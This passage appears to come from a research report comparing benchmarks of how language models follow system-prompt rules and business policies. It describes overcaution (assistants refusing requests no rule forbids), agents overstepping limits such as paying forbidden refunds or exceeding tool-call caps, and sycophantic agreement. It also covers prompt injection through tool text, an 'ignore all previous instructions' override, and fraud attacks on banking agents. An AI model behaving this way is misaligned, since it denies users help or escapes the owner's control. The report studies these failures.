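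The results on instability are weaker evidence than they look, because five chances to fail are enough to explain the low success rates, even if the models got no worse at following the rules as the conversation continued. GPT-4o got through all five turns without a failure in about 32% of conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B in 6%. If every turn had the same independent chance of success as the average turn, the figures would be even lower, at 26% ($0.764^5$) and 2% ($0.469^5$).

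### IHEval

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the requests matched by running the same tasks in three versions. The reference version puts everything in one user message. The aligned version spreads the same instructions over the system prompt, the user's message and other sources. The conflict version adds a lower-ranking instruction that contradicts the main one. For example, the instruction in the system prompt is to list the verbs in the user's text, but the user asks for a Spanish translation. *IHEval* has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which also cover formatting rules, password protection and text returned by tools.

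| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o mini scores 2 points below GPT-4o in the reference version and 26 points below it when instructions conflict. It still beats much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leads because OpenAI trained it on which instructions take priority.

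The open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in the study generally scored lower than larger models in the same families in all three versions, and often lost over 10 points just because the instructions came from several sources. But in most families the larger model gained more on aligned instructions than on conflicting ones, so the gap between aligned and conflicting scores widened with size. Claude 3 Haiku, a small-tier model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks under conflict.

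Llama 3.1 70B scored 59% on SysBench's conflicting requests and 14% on IHEval. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that IHEval's opposing instructions are direct commands to do a different task or use a different format. In 87% of failures on the formatting tasks, the reply followed only the lower-ranking instruction.

These models mostly followed whichever instruction came last. With a formatting rule in the system prompt and one compatible earlier turn, the six models in the table averaged 79.6% compliance with the rule. When the latest message contradicted the rule as well as the earlier turn, they averaged 17.7%. When the rule itself was in the latest message and only the earlier turn contradicted it, they averaged 84.2%. Following the latest instruction is useful when users change their minds, but it also lets them override the system prompt. Stating in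 the system prompt which instructions take priority did not noticeably improve compliance.

### Newer models

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and 365 similar cases without a conflict. In some conflicts, a user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In others, text from a tool, such as an email or a product description, contains an instruction that the user never gave. The table shows selected results. The column for cases without a conflict covers the system-prompt cases.

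| Model | No conflict | User against system prompt | Tool text against user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.9% | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 99.5% | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, reasoning on | 98.0% | 91.2% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, reasoning off | 98.3% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
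| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 94.8% | 60.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-5 Mini nearly matches GPT-5.2, while GPT-5 Nano is far more likely to follow text from a tool. The Gemma model has about 4 billion active parameters and ran in a 4-bit version. It does much better than a Qwen model with nine times as many total parameters. Gemma's score for resisting tool text was 26 points higher with reasoning.

Models also followed a rule more often when the system prompt told them to ignore attempts to override it. On 99 cases in which the user asked directly for something forbidden, average obedience was 93.2% with this instruction and 78.3% without it. Models were slightly worse at resisting indirect requests, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is banned.

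All of these models have at least 10 billion parameters in total. For smaller models, Balp-Straffon and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they tested whether models give the system prompt any priority over the user's message. They put two opposing instructions in the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first one. Then they moved that instruction to the system prompt and measured again. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the system prompt's priority.

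| Model | Effect of moving the rule to the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 points |

In the Gemma 4 family, the effect of putting a rule in the system prompt grows with model size. The two Llama models differ in size but do almost equally badly, and both followed a rule less often when it was in the system prompt. When the user's message began by telling them to ignore all previous instructions, they obeyed the system prompt in at most 2% of replies. Gemma 3 27B shows almost no effect, probably because it has no separate system prompt. Size may help a model learn that the system prompt outranks the user's message, but a large model that hasn't learned this is no safer than a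 small one.

The 41 pairs concern format, wording and style. It is an open question whether the models would rank instructions the same way when a refund is at stake.

### Agreeing with a user's opinion

A model can also give in to a user without breaking a rule. If a customer insists that the kettle's one-year guarantee lasts three years and the assistant agrees, it has made a false statement to please the customer, which researchers call sycophancy. The assistant could also correct the customer about the guarantee and still break the refund rule. The right response to a disputed fact depends on who is correct, while the right response to a disputed rule depends on who has the authority to set it.

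Changing an answer under pressure can be an improvement. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), users disputed Qwen3 4B's answers to multiple-choice questions. With replies limited to 96 tokens, the model gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a 1,024-token limit, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

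Small models also differ greatly in how often they give in to a user's objection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested models on questions they could demonstrably answer correctly and measured how often they abandoned the correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 38.6% of the questions, Mistral 7B for 10.7% and Gemma 2 9B for 0.8%.

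According to Eliav's summary of a widely repeated result, Prasad (2026) ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier turns leaned towards agreement or correction had a considerably larger effect than the conversation's length.

Six models are too few to establish a threshold, since those on either side of it may also differ in their training. Other studies support the point about content more clearly than the one about length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), 32,000 tokens of neutral conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by an average of 1.45 points across 14 models, while conversation that reflected the user's persona raised it in 13 of them. Agreement could still have risen in the smaller models despite the lower average,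 and the study tried only one length of conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used the real chat histories of 38 people and found that agreement tended to rise, but those histories were both long, averaging about 34,000 tokens, and full of information about the users.

Eliav placed false claims in questions about a reference text of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and none of the five models accepted the claims more than 8.3% of the time. Length alone had little effect in that test, although a reference text puts less social pressure on a model than a conversation does. Even if Prasad's threshold is right, it concerns agreement with opinions, so a shop can't use it to predict whether a small model will break the refund rule.

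### A good reason for an exception

Suppose a customer who uses a screen reader asks for the full returns instructions in one message, because they are hard to follow across several replies. The instructions take 150 words. The shop's rules limit each reply to 60 words and don't mention accessibility, but the owner would probably approve a longer one.

Under the order of authority, the assistant should keep to 60 words, because the rule covers every reply and a good reason doesn't give the customer the authority to change it. But the rule limits only length, so the assistant can give the first step and, if the shop allows it, offer to have a colleague email the rest. If it only says that it can't write more than 60 words, it still obeys the rule but shows poor judgement, because it withholds help that no rule forbids.

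Refusing is also a mistake when a request doesn't conflict with any rule. For example, none of the six rules applies if a customer who is going into hospital asks for a parcel to be left with a neighbour. An assistant that refuses because its rules don't mention this is treating anything they don't mention as forbidden.

It is harder to say whether the assistant should ever break a rule that does apply. The main reason not to is that it can't check the customer's story, and a dishonest customer can invent a reason as good as an honest one's. The main reason to do so is that the owner wrote the rule without thinking of this case, so applying it literally may defeat its purpose. The assistant has more reason to keep the refund rule, since a mistake costs money and the rule already sends the case to a manager who can make an exception. Breaking the word limit is easier to justify because an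 unnecessary long reply does almost no harm. An owner who would want the longer reply should still write that exception into the rules, since a model trained on the order of authority has learned to follow both rules alike.

The benchmarks don't make this distinction either. On a conflicting request, SysBench gives credit only for obeying the system prompt, so the 150-word reply would fail. It would also fail on IHEval, which discourages replies that ask for clarification or try to satisfy both sides. IH-Benchmark accepts a refusal if the rule is a prohibition, but not if the rule requires particular content. Such scoring rewards some unhelpful replies, though probably not many. When McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 replies that had resisted instructions in tool text, 79% had fully completed the user's task and another 17% had substantially completed it. IH-Challenge penalises needless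 refusals, but only when the rules permit the request. None of the four benchmarks would penalise a model that always kept to the rule when the customer with the screen reader asked for something else.

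## Following a written policy while acting with tools

An agent can break a rule through its actions as well as its writing. If a shop gives its assistant tools that open orders and pay refunds, the assistant can write a polite and accurate reply while paying a refund that the rules forbid.

Unlike a plain list, a policy also connects its rules. Some rules apply only under a condition, some actions must come before others, and some actions need a check first because they can't be undone. The agent may not know which rule applies until a tool returns the deciding facts partway through the job.

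### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop's assistant has four tools, which let it compare an order number with a postcode, open an order, send a request to a manager and pay a refund. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund.

| Step | What the assistant does | Rule that governs the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the order number and postcode | Rule 1: this comes before any discussion of the order |
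| 2 | Checks that the two match | Rule 1: if they don't match, it goes no further |
| 3 | Opens the order and finds that the kettle cost £80 | Rule 2 starts to apply, because the refund is over £50 |
| 4 | Sends the request to a manager and leaves the refund tool alone | Rule 2 |
| 5 | Tells the customer that a manager will decide | Rule 2: it doesn't promise the money |

Rules 3 to 6, on length, wording, persona and the closing question, apply to the messages at steps 1 and 5 but not to the tool calls.

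The customer never mentions the price, so the assistant learns it at step 3 and has to connect it to rule 2 without a reminder. If the kettle had cost £35, the assistant could have paid the refund itself. The shop can't easily take a payment back, so a fuller policy would tell the assistant to confirm the amount with the customer before paying. An assistant that paid first and confirmed afterward would break that policy, even though it took both steps.

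### Scoring the result of the work

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most later tests of this kind. An agent receives a written policy, a set of tools and a database of invented customers. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer would choose whichever saves more money. Under these instructions, the only correct outcome is for the agent to return the bottle, refund the right card and tell the customer how much each option would save.

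The score for an attempt is the product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The conversation can take any course, and no judge model has to assess it.

But an agent can pass this test and still break its policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. The database ends up the same whether or not the agent asks for it. Similarly, in the shop, the order itself would not show whether the assistant had opened it before checking the postcode.

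An agent can also pass without making much use of the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because the retail rules are close to common sense. The airline policy has more arbitrary rules, such as baggage allowances that vary by ticket class. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2% to 10.8%, but the weaker GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so GPT-3.5 was apparently getting almost nothing from the policy. Yao and colleagues tested no models of 7 or 13 billion parameters because they considered the tasks too difficult for such models.

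*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones. The customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, and the agent must talk the customer through the repair. An attempt succeeds if the phone works at the end. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, while the small-tier GPT-4.1 mini solved about 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the customer's tools itself, so difficulty guiding another person, rather than misreading the policy, caused many of its failures.

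### Succeeding on every attempt

A shop handles the same kind of request many times, so it needs to know how likely an agent is to get it right every time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. The database and the customer's instructions stay the same, but the wording of the conversation varies between attempts.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is:

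$$0.8^8 \approx 17\%$$

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each of *T* tasks *n* times and count the successes, $c_i$. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes, and average this over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only successes, so its pass^2 for that task is 50%. Squaring its 75% success rate would give 56%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

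The 17% figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but its pass^8 is also 80%. The shop would much prefer this agent, because the shop could find out which requests fail and give them to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was a little under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its average success rate of 61.2% would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports newer τ²-bench results for GPT-5.4 as a baseline for its own method of guiding agents.

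| Tasks | One attempt | All four attempts | All four, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% | 17% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 59.6% | 41% |
| Phone support | 38.4% | 19.3% | 2% |

Phone support may be hardest partly because its policy so often requires steps in a fixed order. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of its requirements concern such steps, compared with about 5% in the airline policy and 4% in the retail policy.

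On single attempts at the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 86.5% of the time when it had to prevent a forbidden change, but 43.3% of the time when it had to make a permitted one. An agent that is merely reluctant to act could therefore appear to follow a policy well.

The simulated customer causes some failures. Human reviewers working for Barres and colleagues found that the customer made an error that ruined the task in 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of phone support conversations. If such errors occurred at random in 12% of conversations, even a perfect agent would pass all four attempts only 60% of the time ($0.88^4$), which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's retail score. The errors probably recur on the same tasks, which would reduce their effect on pass^k, but they still make agents look less reliable than they are.

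### Long instructions from real agents

The policies in τ-bench are simplified versions of real ones. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts of 50 working agents, including the coding tool Cursor, and pairs them with realistic requests. The 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. Models write a single response to each one, so the test measures how well they follow long instructions but not how they behave over a whole job.

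| Model | Per-rule accuracy | All-rules accuracy | Conditional rules | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 58.1% | 27.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 26.9% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3% | 20.9% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 19.9% | 36.6% | 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The two Llama models scored about the same despite their difference in size, and the 8-billion-parameter one slightly outscored GPT-4o on conditional rules and rules about tools. Every model in the table broke more than half of these rules, which are the kinds that distinguish a policy from a list of instructions.

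Training models specifically to follow instructions didn't help on this test either. Two 7-billion-parameter models that academic researchers built this way obeyed every rule in only 10% to 11% of cases, about half as often as Llama 3.1 8B.

Later tests have moved from single responses to complete tasks. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tested agents on everyday jobs and found that they are still weak at inferring requirements the user hasn't stated, which some of the jobs demand. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine frontier models 200 problems to solve with tools. A typical problem combined seven kinds of rule, such as a maximum number of tool calls, a required order and a set length for the answer.

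GPT-5.2 solved the most problems without breaking a rule, at 18.2%. A program reported each violation so that the model could correct it, and when corrected violations are allowed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 34.5%. Judging by these scores alone would exaggerate how often models break rules, because a wrong answer also counts as a failure, but every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the problems. The models often exceeded the limit on tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, however many calls they make.

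The nine models are newer than those in AgentIF, but the tasks are also different, so the low scores don't show that models have stopped improving. They also don't show how small models would perform, because Ye and colleagues didn't test any.

### Sixteen agents working with customer records

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) provides a much more recent comparison. It has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, such as payments, travel and customer support. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records.

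Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the tools the agent used, the details it entered, the order of its actions, its replies, the final records and anything it must not do. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check. In one example, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply, its choice of tools and their order all passed, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For the four models the researchers examined this way, checking only the replies would have raised the measured success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

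The table shows 10 of the 16 models. All columns except the last come from the first of three runs. The two middle columns cover the 165 tasks that include at least one prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not use or a record it must not change.

| Model | All tasks | Customer support | Broke no prohibition | Succeeded on the same 165 tasks | Succeeded in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
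| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 92.1% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% | 67.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 60.0% | 91.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.1% | 54.4% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 93.9% | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 56.0% | 92.7% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
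| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 65.6% | 43.2% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 41.6% | 84.8% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 84.8% | 50.3% | 52.4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small-tier model, came first overall in all three runs. It cost an estimated $16 per run, compared with $191 for Claude Opus 5. Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, finished less than a point behind the flagship Sol in the first run. But scores varied widely among small-tier models. The older GPT-4.1 Nano tied for last place, almost 15 points behind GPT-5.4 Nano.

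Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model, came 12th of the 16 models overall but first on customer support, the hardest area for every model. It solved 85 of the 125 support tasks in the first run and Claude Opus 5 solved 82, so the lead could easily be chance. Muse came 15th on retail tasks, so a good result in one area of business is weak evidence about another. It also had the longest average response time, at 85 seconds, although this partly depends on the computers that ran it.

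Obeying prohibitions and completing the work were largely separate skills. Across all 16 models, agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of attempts at the 165 tasks, but fully succeeded in only 66.8%. In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agent broke no prohibition but left out a required action, entered a wrong detail or failed another check.

Nemotron Super 3 obeyed the prohibitions most often, even though it came 14th overall. It also made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, which gave it fewer chances to do something forbidden. Its lead over Gemini was only five tasks out of 165.

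Breaking no prohibition is also a narrower standard than following a policy. The shop's second rule forbids the assistant to promise a large refund and requires it to pass on the request. An assistant that ignored the customer would break this rule without doing anything it prohibits.

All the models worked inside the same software, which made the job easier by splitting up the instructions. At each turn, the model first chose which part of the business the request belonged to, then received the instructions and tools for that part only. A small model that reads a long policy all at once might do worse, given how quickly accuracy falls as the number of rules grows.

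The weaker models' success rates fell more on difficult tasks. GPT-4.1 Nano's fell from 77% on tasks the researchers labelled easy to 50% on hard ones, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's fell from 74% to 50%. Muse lost 6 points and Gemini lost 9. Muse and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning both have 30 billion parameters, so something other than total size must explain most of the difference between them.

Repeated runs also matter when comparing the two Nemotron models. The 120-billion-parameter model had the higher average success rate over three runs (67.3% against 65.1%), but the 30-billion-parameter model succeeded in all three runs on more tasks.

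As far as is publicly known, no model in the table is small by this report's definition. The nearest evidence for open models under 10 billion parameters comes from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which completed about 80% of its data-processing tasks but had no customer policy to follow.

### When a policy has more than one reading

These tests assume that each situation has one correct outcome, but real policies are often too vague for that. The shop's refund rule applies to refunds of "more than £50", but it's unclear whether that includes postage. If a £48 kettle cost £5 to deliver, one assistant could pay the refund and another could send it to a manager, and both decisions would be defensible.

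*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 40 return requests whose outcome depends on how the agent interprets ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, such as the condition that an item must be "unused". Ten simulated customers with different personalities made each request, which gave 400 conversations. The agent's options included a full or partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a person.

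The four models tested (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) often decided identical cases differently. Each model agreed with itself more often than with the others, so the disagreement wasn't just random variation. Each seems to interpret the policy in its own way. A shop that replaces its model could therefore change how its returns policy is applied, even if the policy's text stays the same.

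The customer's personality also affected the outcome. Extraverted and anxious customers received more favourable decisions than agreeable ones, even though the range of defensible outcomes was the same for all. A shop would probably consider this unfair, but a test that only checks whether each decision is permissible would not detect it.

People who reviewed ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, so disagreement here is not evidence that models follow policies badly. The study can't show whether small models interpret policies less consistently than large ones, because it tested only four models and the smallest has 35 billion parameters.

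### Standing instructions for coding agents

Coding agents do some of the longest tasks, which can take hundreds of steps of reading and editing many files, running programs and responding to the results. Developers often keep standing instructions for these agents in a project text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The instructions might be to run the tests before finishing, or never to edit a certain folder.

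*Harness-IF* tests how well models follow such instructions in 60 realistic coding jobs. Each job has 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, project files, the user's messages and descriptions of the agent's tools and skills. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task. The table shows per-rule accuracy for six of the 12 models, on all rules and on the rules that go against what models do by default.

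| Model | All rules | Rules against the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |

Among the Claude models, accuracy rose with each tier, but Haiku, the small-tier model, still scored higher than some other companies' flagship models. All 12 models scored lower, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, on rules that went against their default behavior.

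About 77% of the failures were omissions, where the agent didn't do something a rule required. This is mainly because most of the rules require an action. Agents broke those rules only slightly more often (24% of the time) than they broke prohibitions and upper limits (21%). Checking an agent's work only for forbidden changes would miss most of its failures.

Putting a rule in a project file doesn't seem to make models less likely to follow it. In a separate trial, nine older models received contradictory rules in different locations. The models followed rules in project files, system prompts and users' messages about equally often, and tended to follow these over rules in tool and skill descriptions. The trial used only four pairs of rules, and the ranking of locations varied between models.

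Small differences in the main scores mean little because a judge model contributed to 87% of the verdicts, and it agreed with a different judge only 62% of the time on a sample. Each rule received one verdict for the whole job, so the scores don't measure whether agents obey less as a job goes on.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

When a long job no longer fits in the model's context, software may replace the older part of the history with a summary, usually written by a language model. If the summary omits a rule, the agent can no longer follow it except by chance. This differs from the failures described earlier, in which the rule was still in the context but the model didn't apply it.

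Whether a rule survives when a conversation is summarized depends partly on where the rule came from. Software can keep the system prompt outside the summary and resend it in full. A rule that a user states during the conversation can be lost in the summary, as can a rule from a project file unless the software reloads the file. Repeated summaries add to the risk. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a rule, the rule would survive five summaries only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$).

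A summary can also misstate a rule. "Refunds over £50 need a manager's approval" might become "manager approval requested for kettle", which doesn't cover the next refund. The summary might also keep the £50 limit after the shop has raised it to £75. In Zhu and Yuan's experiment, an outdated reminder usually made models follow the old rule even though the history still included the change, which a summary might remove.

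The facts that a rule depends on can also disappear. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests agents for a simulated bank in which an earlier event can make a later request unsafe. In one kind of attack, a caller nearly guesses a recovery code, then supplies the exact code. The final message looks valid, but the agent should refuse because of the failed guess. In another, a customer admits that money belongs to someone else, then asks to transfer it between two accounts in the same name.

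The four agents in the study resisted between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks, with one attempt at each. The attacks cover many kinds of fraud, so the scores don't isolate the effect of earlier events. But these agents could refer back to the conversation, whereas a summary that said only "caller has supplied the correct code" would omit the one fact that should have stopped the agent.

Model size matters here mostly indirectly. A small model with a shorter context needs summaries sooner, and if it also writes them, it may leave out more. Most of the customer service tests provide little evidence about this risk because their tasks are short. τ-bench allows an agent at most 30 actions, and CRM-Agent-Bench stops after 30 turns.

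### Capable models that exceed their instructions

Training a model to be more skilled can make it worse at following rules. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in two models for coding agents. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Without explicit training on rules in the system prompt, models tended to stop following them reliably. They received no reward on over half of the tasks because they had broken such a rule before anyone evaluated their code.

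Extra reasoning doesn't reliably keep a frontier model within its limits. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.1 kept to limits on particular tools more often when it reasoned first, but it exceeded the limit on total tool calls much more often. They suggest that longer reasoning helps a model plan its use of those tools but also leads it to try more things. Models often failed to correct a violation even after detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and o3 corrected only 19%.

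A limit on tool calls, like the shop's ban on large refunds, restricts what an agent may do. Frontier models often break such limits, so a shop can't assume that a larger or more capable model will follow its instructions.

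## What helps a small model keep its rules

The online shop can get its assistant to follow its rules more reliably without replacing the model. The shop can repeat the rules, show the model fewer of them at a time, train the model further, or have a program or a second model check its replies. Each remedy addresses a different failure. Repeating the 60-word limit may help a model that has the limit in its context but doesn't apply it, though it won't help one that can't keep count of its words.

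### Repeating the rules

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that repeating rules helps models follow them. It added up to six rules between the questions in 71 conversations about images, each with up to 20 turns. One rule was to start every sentence with the letter S, and another was to write no more than four sentences. Each rule applied to all later replies, and a program checked whether the replies followed it. Across three large models, per-rule accuracy averaged 81% at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth.

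The researchers then reran the test with all the current rules repeated at the end of the input. The last column of the table shows the share of previously broken rules that the model followed this time.

| Model | Rules spread through the conversation | Rules also repeated at the end | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

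Epstein and colleagues report that repeating the rules right before the answer raised scores by an average of 22.3 points, and they conclude that the models mainly had trouble retrieving the rules, not following them. This explains Claude's failures well but not Gemini's. Gemini gained the most points, but repetition removed only half of its failures, and it still broke a quarter of the rules. If weaker models generally have more trouble applying rules placed right before the answer, repetition will remove a smaller share of small models' failures too.

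None of the three models is small. When Robinette and colleagues repeated a style rule in every message, Llama 3 8B still broke it in most replies.

A more recent experiment appears to show a larger benefit. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* combined 90 formatting rules with other tasks, such as maths problems, and compared two prompts. In the first, the rule was part of a writing request, and the maths problems came afterwards. In the second, the rule stood alone under a heading in capital letters, and the prompt ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. With five maths problems, o4-mini's accuracy on the rules rose from 67% with the first prompt to 93% with the second, DeepSeek-V3.1's from 72% to 100% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 70% to 98%. Accuracy with the second prompt was at least 90% in every condition.

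However, the second prompt also left out the request to write an essay, so the models only had to solve the problems. With one maths problem, the average reply shrank from 624 tokens to 317. Accuracy was often higher than when the models were given only the essay request, so much of the gain probably came from having less to do.

Another part of the study gives a fairer comparison, because its prompts differed only in whether they ended with the reminder. With one to five rules, the reminder raised all-rules accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Its effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only 10 prompts, so differences this large could be due to chance.

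This reminder told the models to follow their instructions without repeating them. The shop would do better to restate the six rules themselves, as Epstein and colleagues did, and to keep the restatement up to date. It should also check that the answers are still right, because DeepSeek answered 78% of multiple-choice questions correctly with no formatting rule but 68% with a rule and a reminder.

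### Showing only the current step

Repeating a long policy in full may not help much if a model has trouble with it. Ordinary software can instead keep track of the policy and give the model only the part it needs next. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated customer conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms.

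JourneyBench represents each policy as a graph, in which every point is a task and every connection is a permitted next step. For a loan, the agent must verify the customer's identity, check their credit, assess their finances and the risk, and then decide. The researchers compared two ways of giving a model this policy:

- **Static prompt.** The system prompt contains the whole policy, written as if-then statements, and the model can use all the tools from the start.
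- **Dynamic prompt.** The model sees only the instructions and tools for the current task. When a tool returns a result, software checks it against the policy's conditions, selects the next task and replaces the prompt.

A conversation scores 0 if the agent omits a required tool call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details, such as a customer's credit score, that the agent entered correctly. The table shows average scores with the static prompt, then with the dynamic one.

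| Model | All conversations | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 → 0.717 | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 → 0.649 | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 → 0.578 | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 → 0.330 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

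GPT-4o mini, a small-tier model, scored 0.649 with the dynamic prompt, higher than GPT-4o with the static one (0.564). Its lead came entirely from conversations in which a tool failed or information was missing. When nothing went wrong, the dynamic prompt helped neither model, and GPT-4o stayed well ahead. When something did go wrong, agents with the static prompt often went on to the next step anyway, while agents with the dynamic prompt usually stopped, because the software controlled when the next step became available. GPT-4o mini did better because it had fewer decisions to make, not because it became better at following a policy.

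Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled even when nothing went wrong, so that model probably had trouble with the long prompt itself. Llama 3.3 started at the same level but gained far less. A shop therefore can't assume that the weakest model will benefit most.

Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which uses the method for more than 6,000 calls a day in its clients' contact centres. This is good evidence that the method is practical, though the company has an interest in its success.

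### Guiding the agent from outside

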